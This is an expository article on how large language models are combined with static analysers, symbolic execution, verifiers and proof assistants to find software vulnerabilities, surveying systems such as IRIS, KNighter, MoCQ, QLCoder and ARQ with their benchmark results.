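# Combining large language models with formal methods to analyse software: how it works and what it gains

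## What language models and formal analysers each do with code

Program analysis uses software to find out what other software can do when it runs. Developers use it to catch faults before release and, for a small amount of critical code, to prove that certain faults cannot occur. For decades the tools came from formal methods, which derive facts about a program by fixed mathematical rules, so the same input always gives the same answer. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text and source code to continue a piece of text. Given a program, it can describe the faults in plain English. This approach is flexible, but it does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Formal tools can give guarantees, but only after somebody has written a good deal of input for them by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to combine the two by having language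 models write that input.

A small function in the C language makes the differences concrete:

```c
void store(const char *src, int n) {
    char buf[16];
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        buf[i] = src[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    /* ... code that uses buf ... */
}

/* elsewhere in the program */
n = read_length(sock);
store(packet, n);
```

`store` copies `n` bytes from `src` into the 16-byte buffer `buf`. C does not check array bounds, so if `n` is greater than 16, the loop writes past the end of `buf` and overwrites adjacent memory. Attackers have long used such faults to take control of programs, and here `n` comes directly from a network connection. We assume that `src` always holds at least `n` bytes, so only the writing can go wrong. Adding `if (n > 16) return;` at the top of the function fixes the fault. A good tool should report the fault only when that line is missing.

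### What the formal tools take in and put out

An ordinary test runs `store` on one input, so passing with `n` = 10 doesn't show that `store` works with `n` = 17. Formal tools cover many inputs at once, but differ in how they do this and how much help they need.

A static analyser examines code without running it and prints a list of suspected faults. One common type works out the range of values each variable may hold. In the original `store`, nothing limits `n`, so `i` may reach 16 at the line that writes to `buf`, and the analyser reports a possible overflow. After the repair, `n` is at most 16, so `i` stays at 15 or below inside the loop and the analyser no longer reports the overflow.

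Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that follows untrusted data through a program. It needs labels. In the terms that lecture slides from UC Riverside use, a source is a place where tainted data enters, a sink is a place where tainted data should not arrive, and a sanitiser turns tainted data into safe data. University of Maryland's *Static Analysis* (2024), a lecture from a security course, reduces the rest of the job to solving inequalities. Safe data may go anywhere, while tainted data may go only where the code accepts it, which gives the ordering untainted ≤ tainted. Every variable gets a label $q$, and every assignment `x = y` adds the constraint $q_y \le q_x$. Suppose a user has marked `read_length` as a source and the length argument of `store` as a sink. The two calling lines then yield

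$$\text{tainted} \le q_n, \qquad q_n \le \text{untainted}.$$

The left-hand constraint forces $q_n$ to be tainted, and the right-hand one then becomes tainted ≤ untainted, which is false. No choice of labels satisfies both, so the analyser reports a flow from source to sink.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values. The length becomes a symbol $N$, and the tool records the condition for each branch it takes. To enter the loop a seventeenth time, with `i` equal to 16, the program needs $16 < N$. The tool sends this condition to an SMT solver, which takes a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar objects and finds values that make it true, shows that none exist, or returns "unknown". Here the solver can return $N = 17$, which gives a failing test. In the repaired function, the same path also requires $N \le 16$, which contradicts $16 < N$, so the tool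 discards the path as impossible.

Bounded model checking uses the same kind of solver, but it encodes every behaviour of the program up to a fixed number of steps in one formula. The overflow in the faulty `store` happens on the seventeenth pass through the loop, so the checker misses it with a bound of ten passes but finds it with a bound of seventeen. The repaired loop never makes more than sixteen passes, so for that version a bound of seventeen covers every behaviour and the result amounts to a proof.

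Program verifiers work without the bound but need more input from the user. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, is typical. The user writes a specification, a formal statement of what the function must or must never do, and gives each loop an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass through it. The verifier translates these and the code into formulas for an SMT solver, then reports either success or the conditions it failed to prove. For `store`, the user could require that callers pass `n` ≤ 16 and supply the invariant 0 ≤ `i`. Inside the loop `i` < `n` also holds, so the index is between 0 and 15 on every pass, however many there are.

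A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, takes in definitions, a theorem and a proof, and accepts the proof only if a small program called the kernel verifies every step. For `store`, the theorem might be that for every `n` up to 16 and every starting state of memory, the loop writes nothing outside `buf`. To state this theorem, somebody has to define mathematically what C code does. This extra work lets people prove far more than a solver could settle unaided. For example, researchers have used Rocq to prove that an entire C compiler, CompCert, preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

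### Why no automatic tool is right about every program

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits what program analysis can do. Informally, if a question is about what programs do when they run, rather than how their text looks, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

The `store` function shows why. Suppose a program P makes only safe array accesses, and a new program runs P and then calls the faulty `store` with `n` = 17. The new program overflows if and only if P finishes. A perfect overflow detector would therefore determine, for every such P, whether it finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm solves it.

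So an automatic tool that accepts all programs must, on some of them, miss a fault, raise a false alarm or fail to answer. According to the University of Maryland lecture, designers usually avoid failing to answer, since a tool that never stops confuses its users, and settle for some mixture of missed faults and false alarms. Although Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that finds the answer for every program without help, an algorithm can still check an argument somebody has supplied for a particular program, as verifiers and proof assistants do.

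False alarms come from approximation. The University of Maryland lecture gives two examples that use a string passed to a print function, and both also apply to `store`. In the `store` version of the first, the program reads `n` from the network, overwrites it with `n = 8`, then calls `store`. The call is safe, but a simple taint analysis keeps one label per variable for the whole program, so `n` stays tainted and the tool raises an alarm. A flow-sensitive analysis avoids this by giving `n` a new label at each assignment. In the second, the program sets `n` to 8 if a flag is on, reads it from the network otherwise, and calls `store` only if the flag is on. Even a flow-sensitive analysis raises a false alarm here, because it merges the two branches before it reaches the call. A path-sensitive analysis avoids this by attaching to each constraint the condition under which it applies, but it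 takes more computation because the number of paths can double with every branch.

An analysis is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never declares a program free of a fault the program has. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that flags every line is sound. The assumptions also limit what a sound result guarantees. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto quoted in course notes from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), states that virtually all published whole-program analyses are unsound on real programming languages because they do not treat common language features carefully.

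For tools that fall short of soundness, two ratios describe how far. Let TP be the number of reports that are real faults, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of real faults that the tool misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Say a program contains 10 real overflows. A tool that issues 40 reports, 8 of them real, has a precision of 8/40 = 20% and a recall of 8/10 = 80%. A more cautious tool that issues 5 reports, all real, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. According to lecture notes from the University of Central Florida, no analysis can in general have both at 100%, and in security work poor recall leaves vulnerabilities in place while poor precision leads people to ignore the tool. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because it depends on knowing about unreported faults, so researchers mostly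 estimate it on programs whose faults they already know.

### What a language model brings, and what it lacks

None of the formal tools above can tell that `read_length(sock)` returns data an attacker controls unless somebody specifies it. A language model can usually infer this from the names alone, since `sock` is what C programmers call a network socket, and it can also use comments, documentation and the library's conventions. It can use a project's commit history too, which a taint analyser cannot. In a case VentureBeat described, Anthropic's model Claude used the commit history of GhostScript, a widely used interpreter for PostScript and PDF files, to find a missing bounds check elsewhere in the code.

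Because language models rely on names, misleading names can cause them to misread code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed variables and functions without changing the program's behaviour, using either neutral placeholders or names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as the names got worse, and the models' descriptions often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. The effect was smaller when the answer was clear from nearby code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, had models predict the output of 20 short functions. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 63.8% on the original code and 64.2% with neutral names, but only 51.8% with misleading ones. Both studies used small or older models, so the size of the effect in today's strongest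 models is still an open question. Renaming does not affect formal tools in this way. If `read_length` is changed to `validated_length` everywhere, labels included, a taint analyser returns the same answer.

There is also no guarantee that a model has considered every path. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a 2026 essay from Imperial College London, describes a fault in Little CMS, a colour-management library. A guard function checks that the colour model in an incoming file matches the one the library expects, which normally means the numbers of channels match too. But one branch accepts a wildcard without comparing anything, so a crafted file can declare 13 channels where the library expects 1. Much later, a function in a different source file loops 13 times over a 4-byte pixel. According to the essay, a model reading this code follows the plausible route through the guard and judges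 it secure. An exhaustive analysis would check the wildcard branch like any other, if it reached it. The essay also warns that symbolic tools stall on large programs, where pointer arithmetic, file parsing and outside libraries multiply the states to explore.

*Vulnerability Detection* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both weaknesses with two tiny C programs. The first computes a sum that is close to the limit of a 32-bit integer but within it. Every model tested, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, wrongly reported an overflow, while ESBMC, a bounded model checker, ruled one out in 0.73 seconds on a laptop. The second program contains a loop of a billion passes. A model can easily recognise that the loop is harmless, but ESBMC took 46 seconds to check the first million passes and would have needed about 12.7 hours for the rest. The models date from early 2025, and a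 current one would probably get the sum right, if only by running the program. The loop would still take as long to check with any tool that has to unroll it.

Language models can find serious flaws without formal tools. Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Anthropic's testers had given it debuggers and fuzzers (programs that run software on generated inputs until it fails) but no special instructions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find errors in program logic, and the simplest worked best. Such results tend to leave out precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a 2026 essay on Bruce Schneier's website about a later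 Anthropic model, notes that nobody outside the company knew how often the model flagged correct code as vulnerable. It adds that similar models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible faults in code that developers have already fixed.

### The case for joining them

The argument for combining language models with formal methods starts with the cost of proof. In his December 2025 blog post *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had proved correct by 2009. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann reasons that for most software, the bugs cost less than a proof would, so nobody writes one. Other formal tools have smaller versions of the same problem. Taint analysis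 needs labels, symbolic execution needs a harness (a small driver program that sets up inputs and surroundings), and verifiers need invariants and specifications. These are all text, which language models can produce cheaply.

Language models make things up, and in most uses a person has to catch the errors. Kleppmann argues that with proofs "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and has itself been verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting through.

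Events since then have largely confirmed the part about how much work proofs take. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by one of the developers of the CertiRocq compiler, describes how Claude produced a 7,800-line proof about that compiler in roughly four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. By October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) had reported proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

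But Kleppmann's argument covers proofs, which are unusual in that the tool that receives them can check whether they are correct. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is worth little. Keles (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, written after a year in which formal verification did go mainstream. Keles argues that proofs need no outside review, but that the definitions, the mathematical model of the machine and the prover itself do. These belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish its stated result.

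### Checked proposals and unchecked inputs

The distinction Keles draws for proofs applies to every combination of a model with a formal tool. The tool verifies some of what the model writes before using it (checked proposals) and accepts the rest without verification (unchecked input).

Suppose a model has to supply the loop invariant for the repaired `store`, and it proposes the loop's own condition, `i` < `n`. This is wrong because `i` equals `n` after the last pass. The verifier fails to prove it and returns an error, the model then proposes 0 ≤ `i`, and the proof succeeds. The wrong guess delays the proof by a few seconds. If the model never finds a usable invariant, the user is left without a proof for a correct function. But no invariant will make a properly working verifier certify the faulty `store` as safe for every `n`.

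Suppose the model labels sources for a taint analysis and wrongly marks `read_length` as returning trusted data, perhaps because a nearby comment mentions validation. This removes the constraint tainted ≤ $q_n$. The remaining constraint, $q_n$ ≤ untainted, is easy to satisfy, so the analyser reports no illegal flow. Every step of its calculation is correct, but the program still overflows when a packet's stated length is 17 bytes. If the model instead labels a harmless constant as a source, the analyser raises a false alarm. Unlike a wrong invariant, which only wastes time, a wrong label changes the result because the analyser has nothing to check it against.

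A verifier can assume a condition in one part of a program and have to prove it in another. When it verifies `store`, it assumes the requirement `n` ≤ 16 from the function's specification. If it also verifies the calling code, it must try to prove there that `n` is at most 16, which exposes the missing check. If the caller is outside the verified part, the assumption goes untested, and `store` passes even though the program is unsafe.

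| Tool | What people used to write by hand | Does the tool check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taint analysis | Labels for sources, sinks and sanitisers | No |
| Symbolic execution, bounded model checking | Harness, and stubs that stand in for missing code | No |
| Program verifier | Loop invariants | Yes |
| Program verifier | Specification | No, apart from requirements on callers it also verifies |
| Proof assistant | Proof | Yes |
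| Proof assistant | Theorem and definitions | Only that they are well formed |

Some systems test a model's claims without proving them. CODE-AUGUR, which the Imperial College essay describes, has a model write its security assumptions into the source code as assertions, then runs a fuzzer to try to violate them. For `store` the assertion might be `n` ≤ 16, and a fuzzer that reaches it with `n` = 17 has found either a fault in the program or a mistake in the assumption. If the fuzzer runs all night without finding a violation, that is useful evidence for the assumption but well short of a proof.

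Mitchell and Wang (2026) state in *Agentic Interpretation* that the generate-and-check pattern works because a formal tool can validate what the model contributes. They add that a model can also safely steer an analysis through choices that cannot affect its soundness, such as which path to explore first. Many questions that matter in practice fit neither pattern. No verifier can settle, for example, whether a third-party parser is safe or whether a newly published vulnerability affects the version in use, because the answers depend on documentation and security advisories.

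A taint analyser does not check the source labels it is given, whether they come from a model or a security engineer. Engineers make mistakes and leave libraries out, so judging a model's labels requires measuring how often they are wrong compared with the labels they replace, or with having none.

Mitchell and Wang also suggest recording how far each judgment deserves trust. Their scale has five steps: the model's judgment alone; a judgment that points to a specific piece of evidence; evidence shown to apply to the version being analysed; agreement between independent sources; and validation by source inspection, a deterministic tool or a human audit. The label "`read_length` is trusted" would start at the bottom and move up if, for example, someone read the function's source. Each piece of evidence must keep its own strength and trust level together. Otherwise, merging strong evidence from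 the model alone with weak evidence from a real check could yield "strong, checked", even though no check had established strong evidence. They have not yet built the system, and they concede that it could not correct a model that consistently misjudges evidence, although it would record the misjudgments where an auditor could find them.

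## Language models that write the rules for a static analyser

A taint analysis needs labels for sources, sinks and sanitisers, and a query that defines which flows count as faults. A language model can do a small part of this work by labelling library functions, or nearly all of it by writing complete queries. The analyser does not check the labels or the queries, so the accuracy of the results depends heavily on what the designers test the model's output against.

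### Labelling library functions

*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) gives the model the smallest role. The system is built around CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which turns a program into a database and searches it with queries. CodeQL comes with hand-written labels for more than 360 Java library modules, but real projects also call functions outside those modules, for which it has no labels.

The user gives IRIS a Java project and a class of weakness, such as path traversal, where an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended directory. CodeQL lists the library functions the project calls, plus the project's own public functions, which other programs may call with untrusted data. The language model receives these functions in batches, with their names, type signatures and some documentation, and returns labels. For example, it might mark the first argument of `Runtime.exec`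 as a sink for command injection, in which an attacker gets the system to run a command. CodeQL then searches for paths from sources to sinks, using a human-written query for that class of weakness. Finally, the model examines the code along each path and discards those it classifies as harmless.

The alarm condition is easy to state formally. CodeQL represents the program as a graph whose nodes are expressions and statements and whose edges $E$ show where data or control can flow. For a weakness class $C$, the labels pick out a set of sources $S_C$, a set of sinks $T_C$ and a set of sanitisers $Z_C$. CodeQL raises an alarm if there is a path $v_1, \dots, v_k$ with

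$$v_1 \in S_C, \qquad v_k \in T_C, \qquad (v_i, v_{i+1}) \in E \ \text{ for every } i < k, \qquad v_i \notin Z_C \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Adding a node to $S_C$ or $T_C$ can only create alarms, and adding one to $Z_C$ can only remove them. The analyser therefore misses real faults when a source or sink is missing or a sanitiser is wrong. It raises false alarms when a source or sink is wrong, as with `read_length`, or when a sanitiser is missing.

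IRIS uses the model to label only sources and sinks, because sanitisers vary little across the weaknesses it covers. Unnecessary labels therefore waste the user's time but do not hide faults at this stage. IRIS does miss faults when the model leaves labels out, including some faults that CodeQL would have found, because it uses the model's labels in place of CodeQL's own. It can also miss faults in the last step, when the model wrongly dismisses a path and the user never sees it.

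CodeQL missed a fault in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules, because it lacked the necessary labels. The library's `isValid` function accepts a string from outside. If the string is not a valid schedule, the code copies it into an error message and passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, a validation-library function that executes any expressions in the text. An attacker can therefore run commands on the server by submitting a string that contains such an expression. With labels from the model, CodeQL reported eight paths, and the filter removed five false ones and kept the real one.

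To measure the effect more broadly, Li, Dutta and Naik assembled CWE-Bench-Java, a set of 120 known vulnerabilities in 120 Java projects averaging 300,000 lines of code. It covers path traversal (55 cases), cross-site scripting (31), code injection (21) and command injection (13). A tool counts as detecting a vulnerability if at least one path it reports passes through code that the official fix changed. Reported paths that miss that code count as false positives. The false discovery rate is the share of reported paths that are false positives, averaged over the projects in which the tool reported anything.

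| Tool and model | Detected, of 120 | Average false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 27 | 90.0% |
| IRIS, GPT-4 | 55 | 84.8% |
| IRIS, Llama 3 70B | 54 | 91.0% |
| IRIS, DeepSeek Coder 7B | 52 | 95.4% |
| IRIS, GPT-3.5 | 47 | 90.4% |
| IRIS, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 47 | 92.4% |
| IRIS, Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 91.2% |
| IRIS, Llama 3 8B | 41 | 95.6% |

All the models, including the January 2024 version of GPT-4, date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current ones. Every model still found more than CodeQL did alone. DeepSeek Coder, with only 7 billion parameters, came within three detections of GPT-4, but about 95% of its paths were false. The smaller models tended to label too many functions, which, under the alarm condition, raises both detections and false alarms. They were also poor at the final filtering, which improved precision only for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama.

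The false discovery rates are upper bounds, because a path to a real but unrecorded vulnerability counts as false. When Li, Dutta and Naik examined 50 of the GPT-4 alarms by hand, 27 showed a "potential attack surface", which would put the rate at 46%. A potential attack surface is a looser standard than a confirmed vulnerability, so the true rate is probably higher. In the current versions of 30 projects, IRIS also found four previously unknown vulnerabilities that CodeQL alone did not detect.

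In a manual check, a little over 70% of GPT-4's labels were correct, and they included 87% of the sinks that CodeQL's own engineers had labelled. Swapping one set of labels at a time shows how much the omissions matter. With GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, IRIS found 36 vulnerabilities. With CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks, it found only 24, fewer than with CodeQL's own labels, because detections of path traversal fell from 22 to 10. It reached the 55 detections only with both sets from GPT-4. No set of labels helped much with command injection, where IRIS found 3 of 13 cases. Many of those attacks pass through side effects such as writing a file, which CodeQL has trouble following.

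Later systems have done better on the same benchmark. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detected 65% of the 120 vulnerabilities with a false positive rate of 59.8%. Its model also searches for faults itself and investigates each alarm with tools, so the gain does not come from better labels alone. The *IRIS* project page lists 93 further vulnerabilities added to the benchmark in August 2025.

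Labels also matter outside Java and taint analysis. To find a memory leak in C, an analyser needs labels for the functions that allocate and release memory, and large projects define their own. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on 50 known leaks, and it found 3. When they supplied a complete list of allocation and release functions, it found 28. Finding the other 22 would require better queries or a better analyser.

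### Checkers learned from past patches

IRIS depends on people to write the query for each class of weakness. KNighter (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead gets bug patterns from a project's history. A patch that fixes a bug shows the code with and without the mistake, and developers have often made the same mistake elsewhere. KNighter gives the patch to a language model, which writes a checker for that mistake. The checker is a plug-in for the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool for C and C++ based on symbolic execution.

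If the checker does not compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. KNighter then tests the checker on the original patch to see whether it distinguishes the faulty code from the repaired code. A further loop uses false alarms to make the checker more precise. The resulting checkers found 92 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel, which had been present for an average of 4.3 years. Developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

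These are real bugs in heavily reviewed code, but counting them does not show how many the checkers missed. Two later tests on known bugs measured this, and KNighter did poorly in both. In *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), who were developing a rival system, gave KNighter 74 examples. It produced valid checkers for 28, which found 57 of 138 other vulnerabilities and raised 16 false alarms. Many checkers looked for the exact variable or function names in the example, so they failed on code that used different ones.

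Li, Jiang and colleagues generated checkers from 18 patches used in the original KNighter study, once with the original model, o3-mini, and once with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. They ran both sets on code with 110 known bugs, which were memory leaks, uses of freed memory and null-pointer errors. Neither set found any of them. For the GPT-5.4 set, they attributed 97 of the misses to functions the checkers did not cover or calls they did not examine, and 13 to patterns that were too narrow. For example, a checker might look only for `kfree`, the kernel's usual function for releasing memory, and so miss a message allocated with `nlmsg_new`.

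These failures are compatible with the 92 discoveries because a checker made from one patch looks for other instances of the same mistake. The kernel is large enough to contain many, but a sample of 110 mostly unrelated bugs may contain none. The newer model did not help, probably because a single patch still contains only one version of the mistake. KNighter is therefore useful for finding bugs similar to one that developers have just fixed, but a clean result from its checkers is weak evidence that the rest of the code is free of bugs.

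### Complete patterns in a reduced query language

The other system, MoCQ, has the model write a complete pattern, including the sources, sinks, sanitisers and conditions on the order of events. The model writes these patterns as queries for CodeQL and for Joern, an open-source analyser that stores a program as a graph. Models' training data contains few examples of either query language. In one test, GPT-4o wrote a Joern query that left out `cpg`, the object that queries normally start with, and searched for an operator under a name Joern does not use.

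MoCQ's first remedy is to make the query language smaller. A model reads the analyser's documentation and source code, then selects the operations that vulnerability queries need. This cut Joern's 4,591 operations to 2,387 and CodeQL's 12,934 to 4,268. Li, Yao and colleagues inspected 50 of the removed Joern and CodeQL operations and found that 45 had an equivalent among those that remained. The other five were for debugging or for programming languages outside the study.

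The second remedy is detailed feedback. MoCQ shows the model a program with a known vulnerability, and the model writes a query as a series of blocks, each responsible for one step of the search. A validator runs the query on that program and records what each block finds. Suppose a query has to find an assignment that alters a JavaScript object's prototype, from which other objects inherit their behaviour. If the first block should locate the prototype but returns nothing, the feedback shows that this block is wrong, which a bare "not detected" would not. The model has up to 20 attempts. Li, Yao and colleagues call this symbolic validation, but it tests the query on a known example and proves nothing about other programs. To make the query work more widely, the model then removes conditions that depend on particular names, reduces false alarms in the example's project and merges the queries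 for each vulnerability type.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, MoCQ succeeded on 164 of 212 examples (77%). An earlier query already detected 41 of these. The success rate fell to 50% with the full query language and to 10% with no description of the language. MoCQ gives the model feedback on syntax errors, on crashes and on queries that run but miss the example. Removing any one kind of feedback cut the success rate to about 5% or less.

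Li, Yao and colleagues then ran the model's queries on 343 vulnerabilities from other projects, in C and C++, Java, PHP and JavaScript. The queries found 269 and raised 197 false alarms. Expert-written queries for the same analysers found 222, with 184 false alarms. Together, the two sets found 292, with 229 false alarms, so each found some that the other missed. The experts had overlooked, for instance, that PHP treats `echo` and `eCHo` as the same command, while the model was worse at multi-step SQL injections. Li, Yao and colleagues count 46 patterns that the expert queries lacked, though 34 of these are similar PHP operations that exploit one file format.

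MoCQ missed 74 of the 343 vulnerabilities. Incomplete patterns caused 28 of these misses, in some cases because a source label was missing. Better queries would not have found the other 46, because the analyser could not work out where some calls led or what types some variables had.

### Separating the queries from the labels

IRIS supplies labels to queries that people wrote, and MoCQ writes the queries. Li, Yao and colleagues tested all four combinations on 132 Java vulnerabilities, with CodeQL as the analyser throughout:

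| Queries | Labels | Found, of 132 | False alarms | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's own | CodeQL's own | 37 | 254 | 87.3% |
| CodeQL's own | IRIS | 68 | 324 | 82.7% |
| MoCQ | CodeQL's own | 55 | 256 | 82.3% |
| MoCQ | IRIS | 82 | 383 | 82.4% |

IRIS's labels contributed more than MoCQ's generated queries. The labels added 31 detections with CodeQL's queries and 27 with MoCQ's, while the generated queries added 18 with CodeQL's labels and 14 with IRIS's. Together they added 45 detections, close to the 49 expected if their gains did not overlap. A team that already has decent queries for a class of weakness would therefore do well to start with the labels, which are also easier to ask a model for.

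Two features of the test limit this conclusion. More than half of the 132 vulnerabilities came from CWE-Bench-Java, which the IRIS team had built to evaluate its own system. Using CodeQL also put MoCQ at a disadvantage. In the languages that both analysers support, MoCQ handled 53% of its examples with CodeQL and 77% with Joern. Its Joern queries found 105 of the same 132 Java vulnerabilities with 81 false alarms, a better result than any in the table. The choice of analyser therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of what to ask the model for.

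### Queries written from vulnerability records

A public record of a vulnerability usually includes a description and a link to the fix. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QLCoder*, used these records to generate a CodeQL query for each known vulnerability. Their condition for success is stricter than MoCQ's, because the query must also stay silent once developers have fixed the fault. Let $Q(G)$ be the set of paths that query $Q$ reports in program graph $G$, and let $\Delta$ be the nodes that the fix changed. The query must compile and run, and it must satisfy

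$$\exists\, \pi \in Q(G_{\text{vulnerable}}):\ \pi \cap \Delta \neq \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall\, \pi \in Q(G_{\text{fixed}}):\ \pi \cap \Delta = \varnothing.$$

The query must not report the fixed version, so the model has to identify what made the code safe. For example, a storage server called local-s3 parsed XML from web requests without disabling document type definitions, a feature that lets an XML file refer to outside resources. An attacker could use this feature to read data from the internal network. The fix disabled it with one setting. A query that only traces data from the request to the parser would report both versions. To pass, the model has to include the new setting as a sanitiser, a kind of rule that IRIS does not prompt its model for.

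QLCoder runs for up to ten rounds. In each round, an agent (a model that can call tools repeatedly) has up to 50 turns to look up documentation, retrieve example queries and check syntax before it submits a query. The system then runs the query on both versions and returns the compilation errors, the number of matches and the paths the query reported.

Using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, QLCoder produced a successful query for 94 of 176 Java vulnerabilities, or 53%. The average cost was $2.90 and the average time about an hour. In a smaller test on 20 vulnerabilities, it succeeded on 50%, compared with 10% for the same agent with the feedback loop but without QLCoder's tools. Without these tools, the agent's queries often detected the fault but still reported it after the fix.

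QLCoder's results may partly reflect vulnerabilities that were in the model's training data. It succeeded on 58% of the 111 vulnerabilities published before 2025 and 46% of the 65 from 2025, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the training data runs to March 2025 and may include some of the later group.

On 130 vulnerabilities that all three tools could analyse, QLCoder's queries detected 80%, compared with 35% for IRIS and 20% for CodeQL. Average precision was 67% for QLCoder, 3% for IRIS and 6% for CodeQL. But QLCoder had the description and fix for each vulnerability, while IRIS and CodeQL had no information about them. The figures therefore show that QLCoder can describe a known vulnerability precisely, but not that it would find more unknown ones than IRIS.

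The success condition does not require testing the query on a third program. A query could pass because it names a class that exists only in that project, or because it treats too many operations as sanitisers and so would miss real faults elsewhere. Wang, Li and colleagues report that one of their queries led to two previously unknown bugs in two other projects, which is encouraging but is evidence about only one query. The safest use is regression testing, where a project runs the query on each new version of its own code to check that an old vulnerability has not returned.

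### Repairing queries by running small programs

Many queries already exist, and some have known flaws that nobody has fixed. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ARQ*, published in August 2026, used models to repair 12 of CodeQL's official queries for C and C++. One of them looks for double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice, which can corrupt memory. The query missed this case:

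```c
char *p = malloc(16);
if (a) free(p);
if (b) free(p);
```

If `a` and `b` are both true, the program frees `p` twice. The original query connected two calls to `free` only if they were in the same branch of an `if` statement, so it reported nothing.

ARQ looks for such gaps by having the model write two short, nearly identical programs, one that the query should judge correctly and one on which it should fail. ARQ compiles both with the compiler's sanitizers (unrelated to sanitisers in taint analysis), which add checks that report memory errors as a program runs. It then runs the programs and compares the results with CodeQL's. If a program frees the same memory twice and CodeQL reports nothing, the query is wrong. The model then edits the query, and ARQ accepts the edit only if the new query gives the right answer on this pair and on all the programs from earlier rounds. ARQ alternates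 between looking for missed faults and looking for false alarms so that it does not simply make the query broader each time.

Sanitizer results are stronger evidence than the model's opinion of a query, but they are more reliable for confirming errors than for ruling them out. A report shows that the error happens, but ARQ also takes a run without a report to mean that the program is safe. If the program has a fault that the run did not trigger, ARQ could revise the query to ignore that fault.

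Wang, Ke and colleagues tested the repaired queries on two collections of small programs: Juliet, which experts wrote for testing analysers, and FormAI, which bounded model checkers had labelled. The counts below are correct reports, added up over all the queries:

| Queries | Juliet | FormAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeQL | 5,110 | 7,009 |
| ARQ with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7,957 | 15,406 |
| ARQ with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,489 | 12,805 |
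| ARQ with GPT-5.4 | 4,946 | 12,457 |

Precision was at least 98% in every case. All three models are from 2026, though they ran with little or no extended reasoning to save money. Wang, Ke and colleagues repeated the experiment without letting the models run CodeQL or the sanitizers, to see what running them contributed. In five of the six combinations of model and collection, the edited queries then found fewer faults than the originals. The models had reported weaknesses that didn't exist in queries that were already cautious, and their edits removed correct detections.

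Results varied widely between queries, which the totals don't show. GPT-5.4 made the Juliet result slightly worse overall. Most of its gain on FormAI came from a single query about miscalculated buffer sizes, which went from 112 correct reports to 5,745. Gemini's version of the query for uses of freed memory more than doubled its correct reports on FormAI, from 350 to 831, but on Juliet it fell from 153 to none. Evidently, a query can stop detecting a whole group of faults even when it is retested on a handful of earlier programs. The labels in both collections are also too coarse to show whether a query still detects the specific fault it is named after.

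Results on real code are few but encouraging. ARQ repaired a query so that it handled three examples from open CodeQL bug reports, one of them 27 months old. In seven widely used projects with about 985,000 lines of code, the repaired queries found two possible bugs that the originals had missed. The maintainers of zlib, a compression library, confirmed one of them.

### How much the model should do

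These systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether giving the model a larger role is better. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) varied the model's role while keeping the task the same. The task was to answer a plain-English question about a Java program, such as how user input reaches a certain database call, by querying Joern.

In the first design, the model wrote the Joern query itself, using documentation and examples. In the second, it filled in a form with fixed fields in JSON, a common data format, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. For a question about data flow, the model entered the names of the function where the data starts and the call where it ends. In the third, the model worked as an agent with five analysis tools and up to ten steps. Four models each attempted all 20 tasks three times. The table gives the share of attempts that returned the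 right result.

| Model | Writes the query | Fills in the form | Works as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | excluded, technical failures |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

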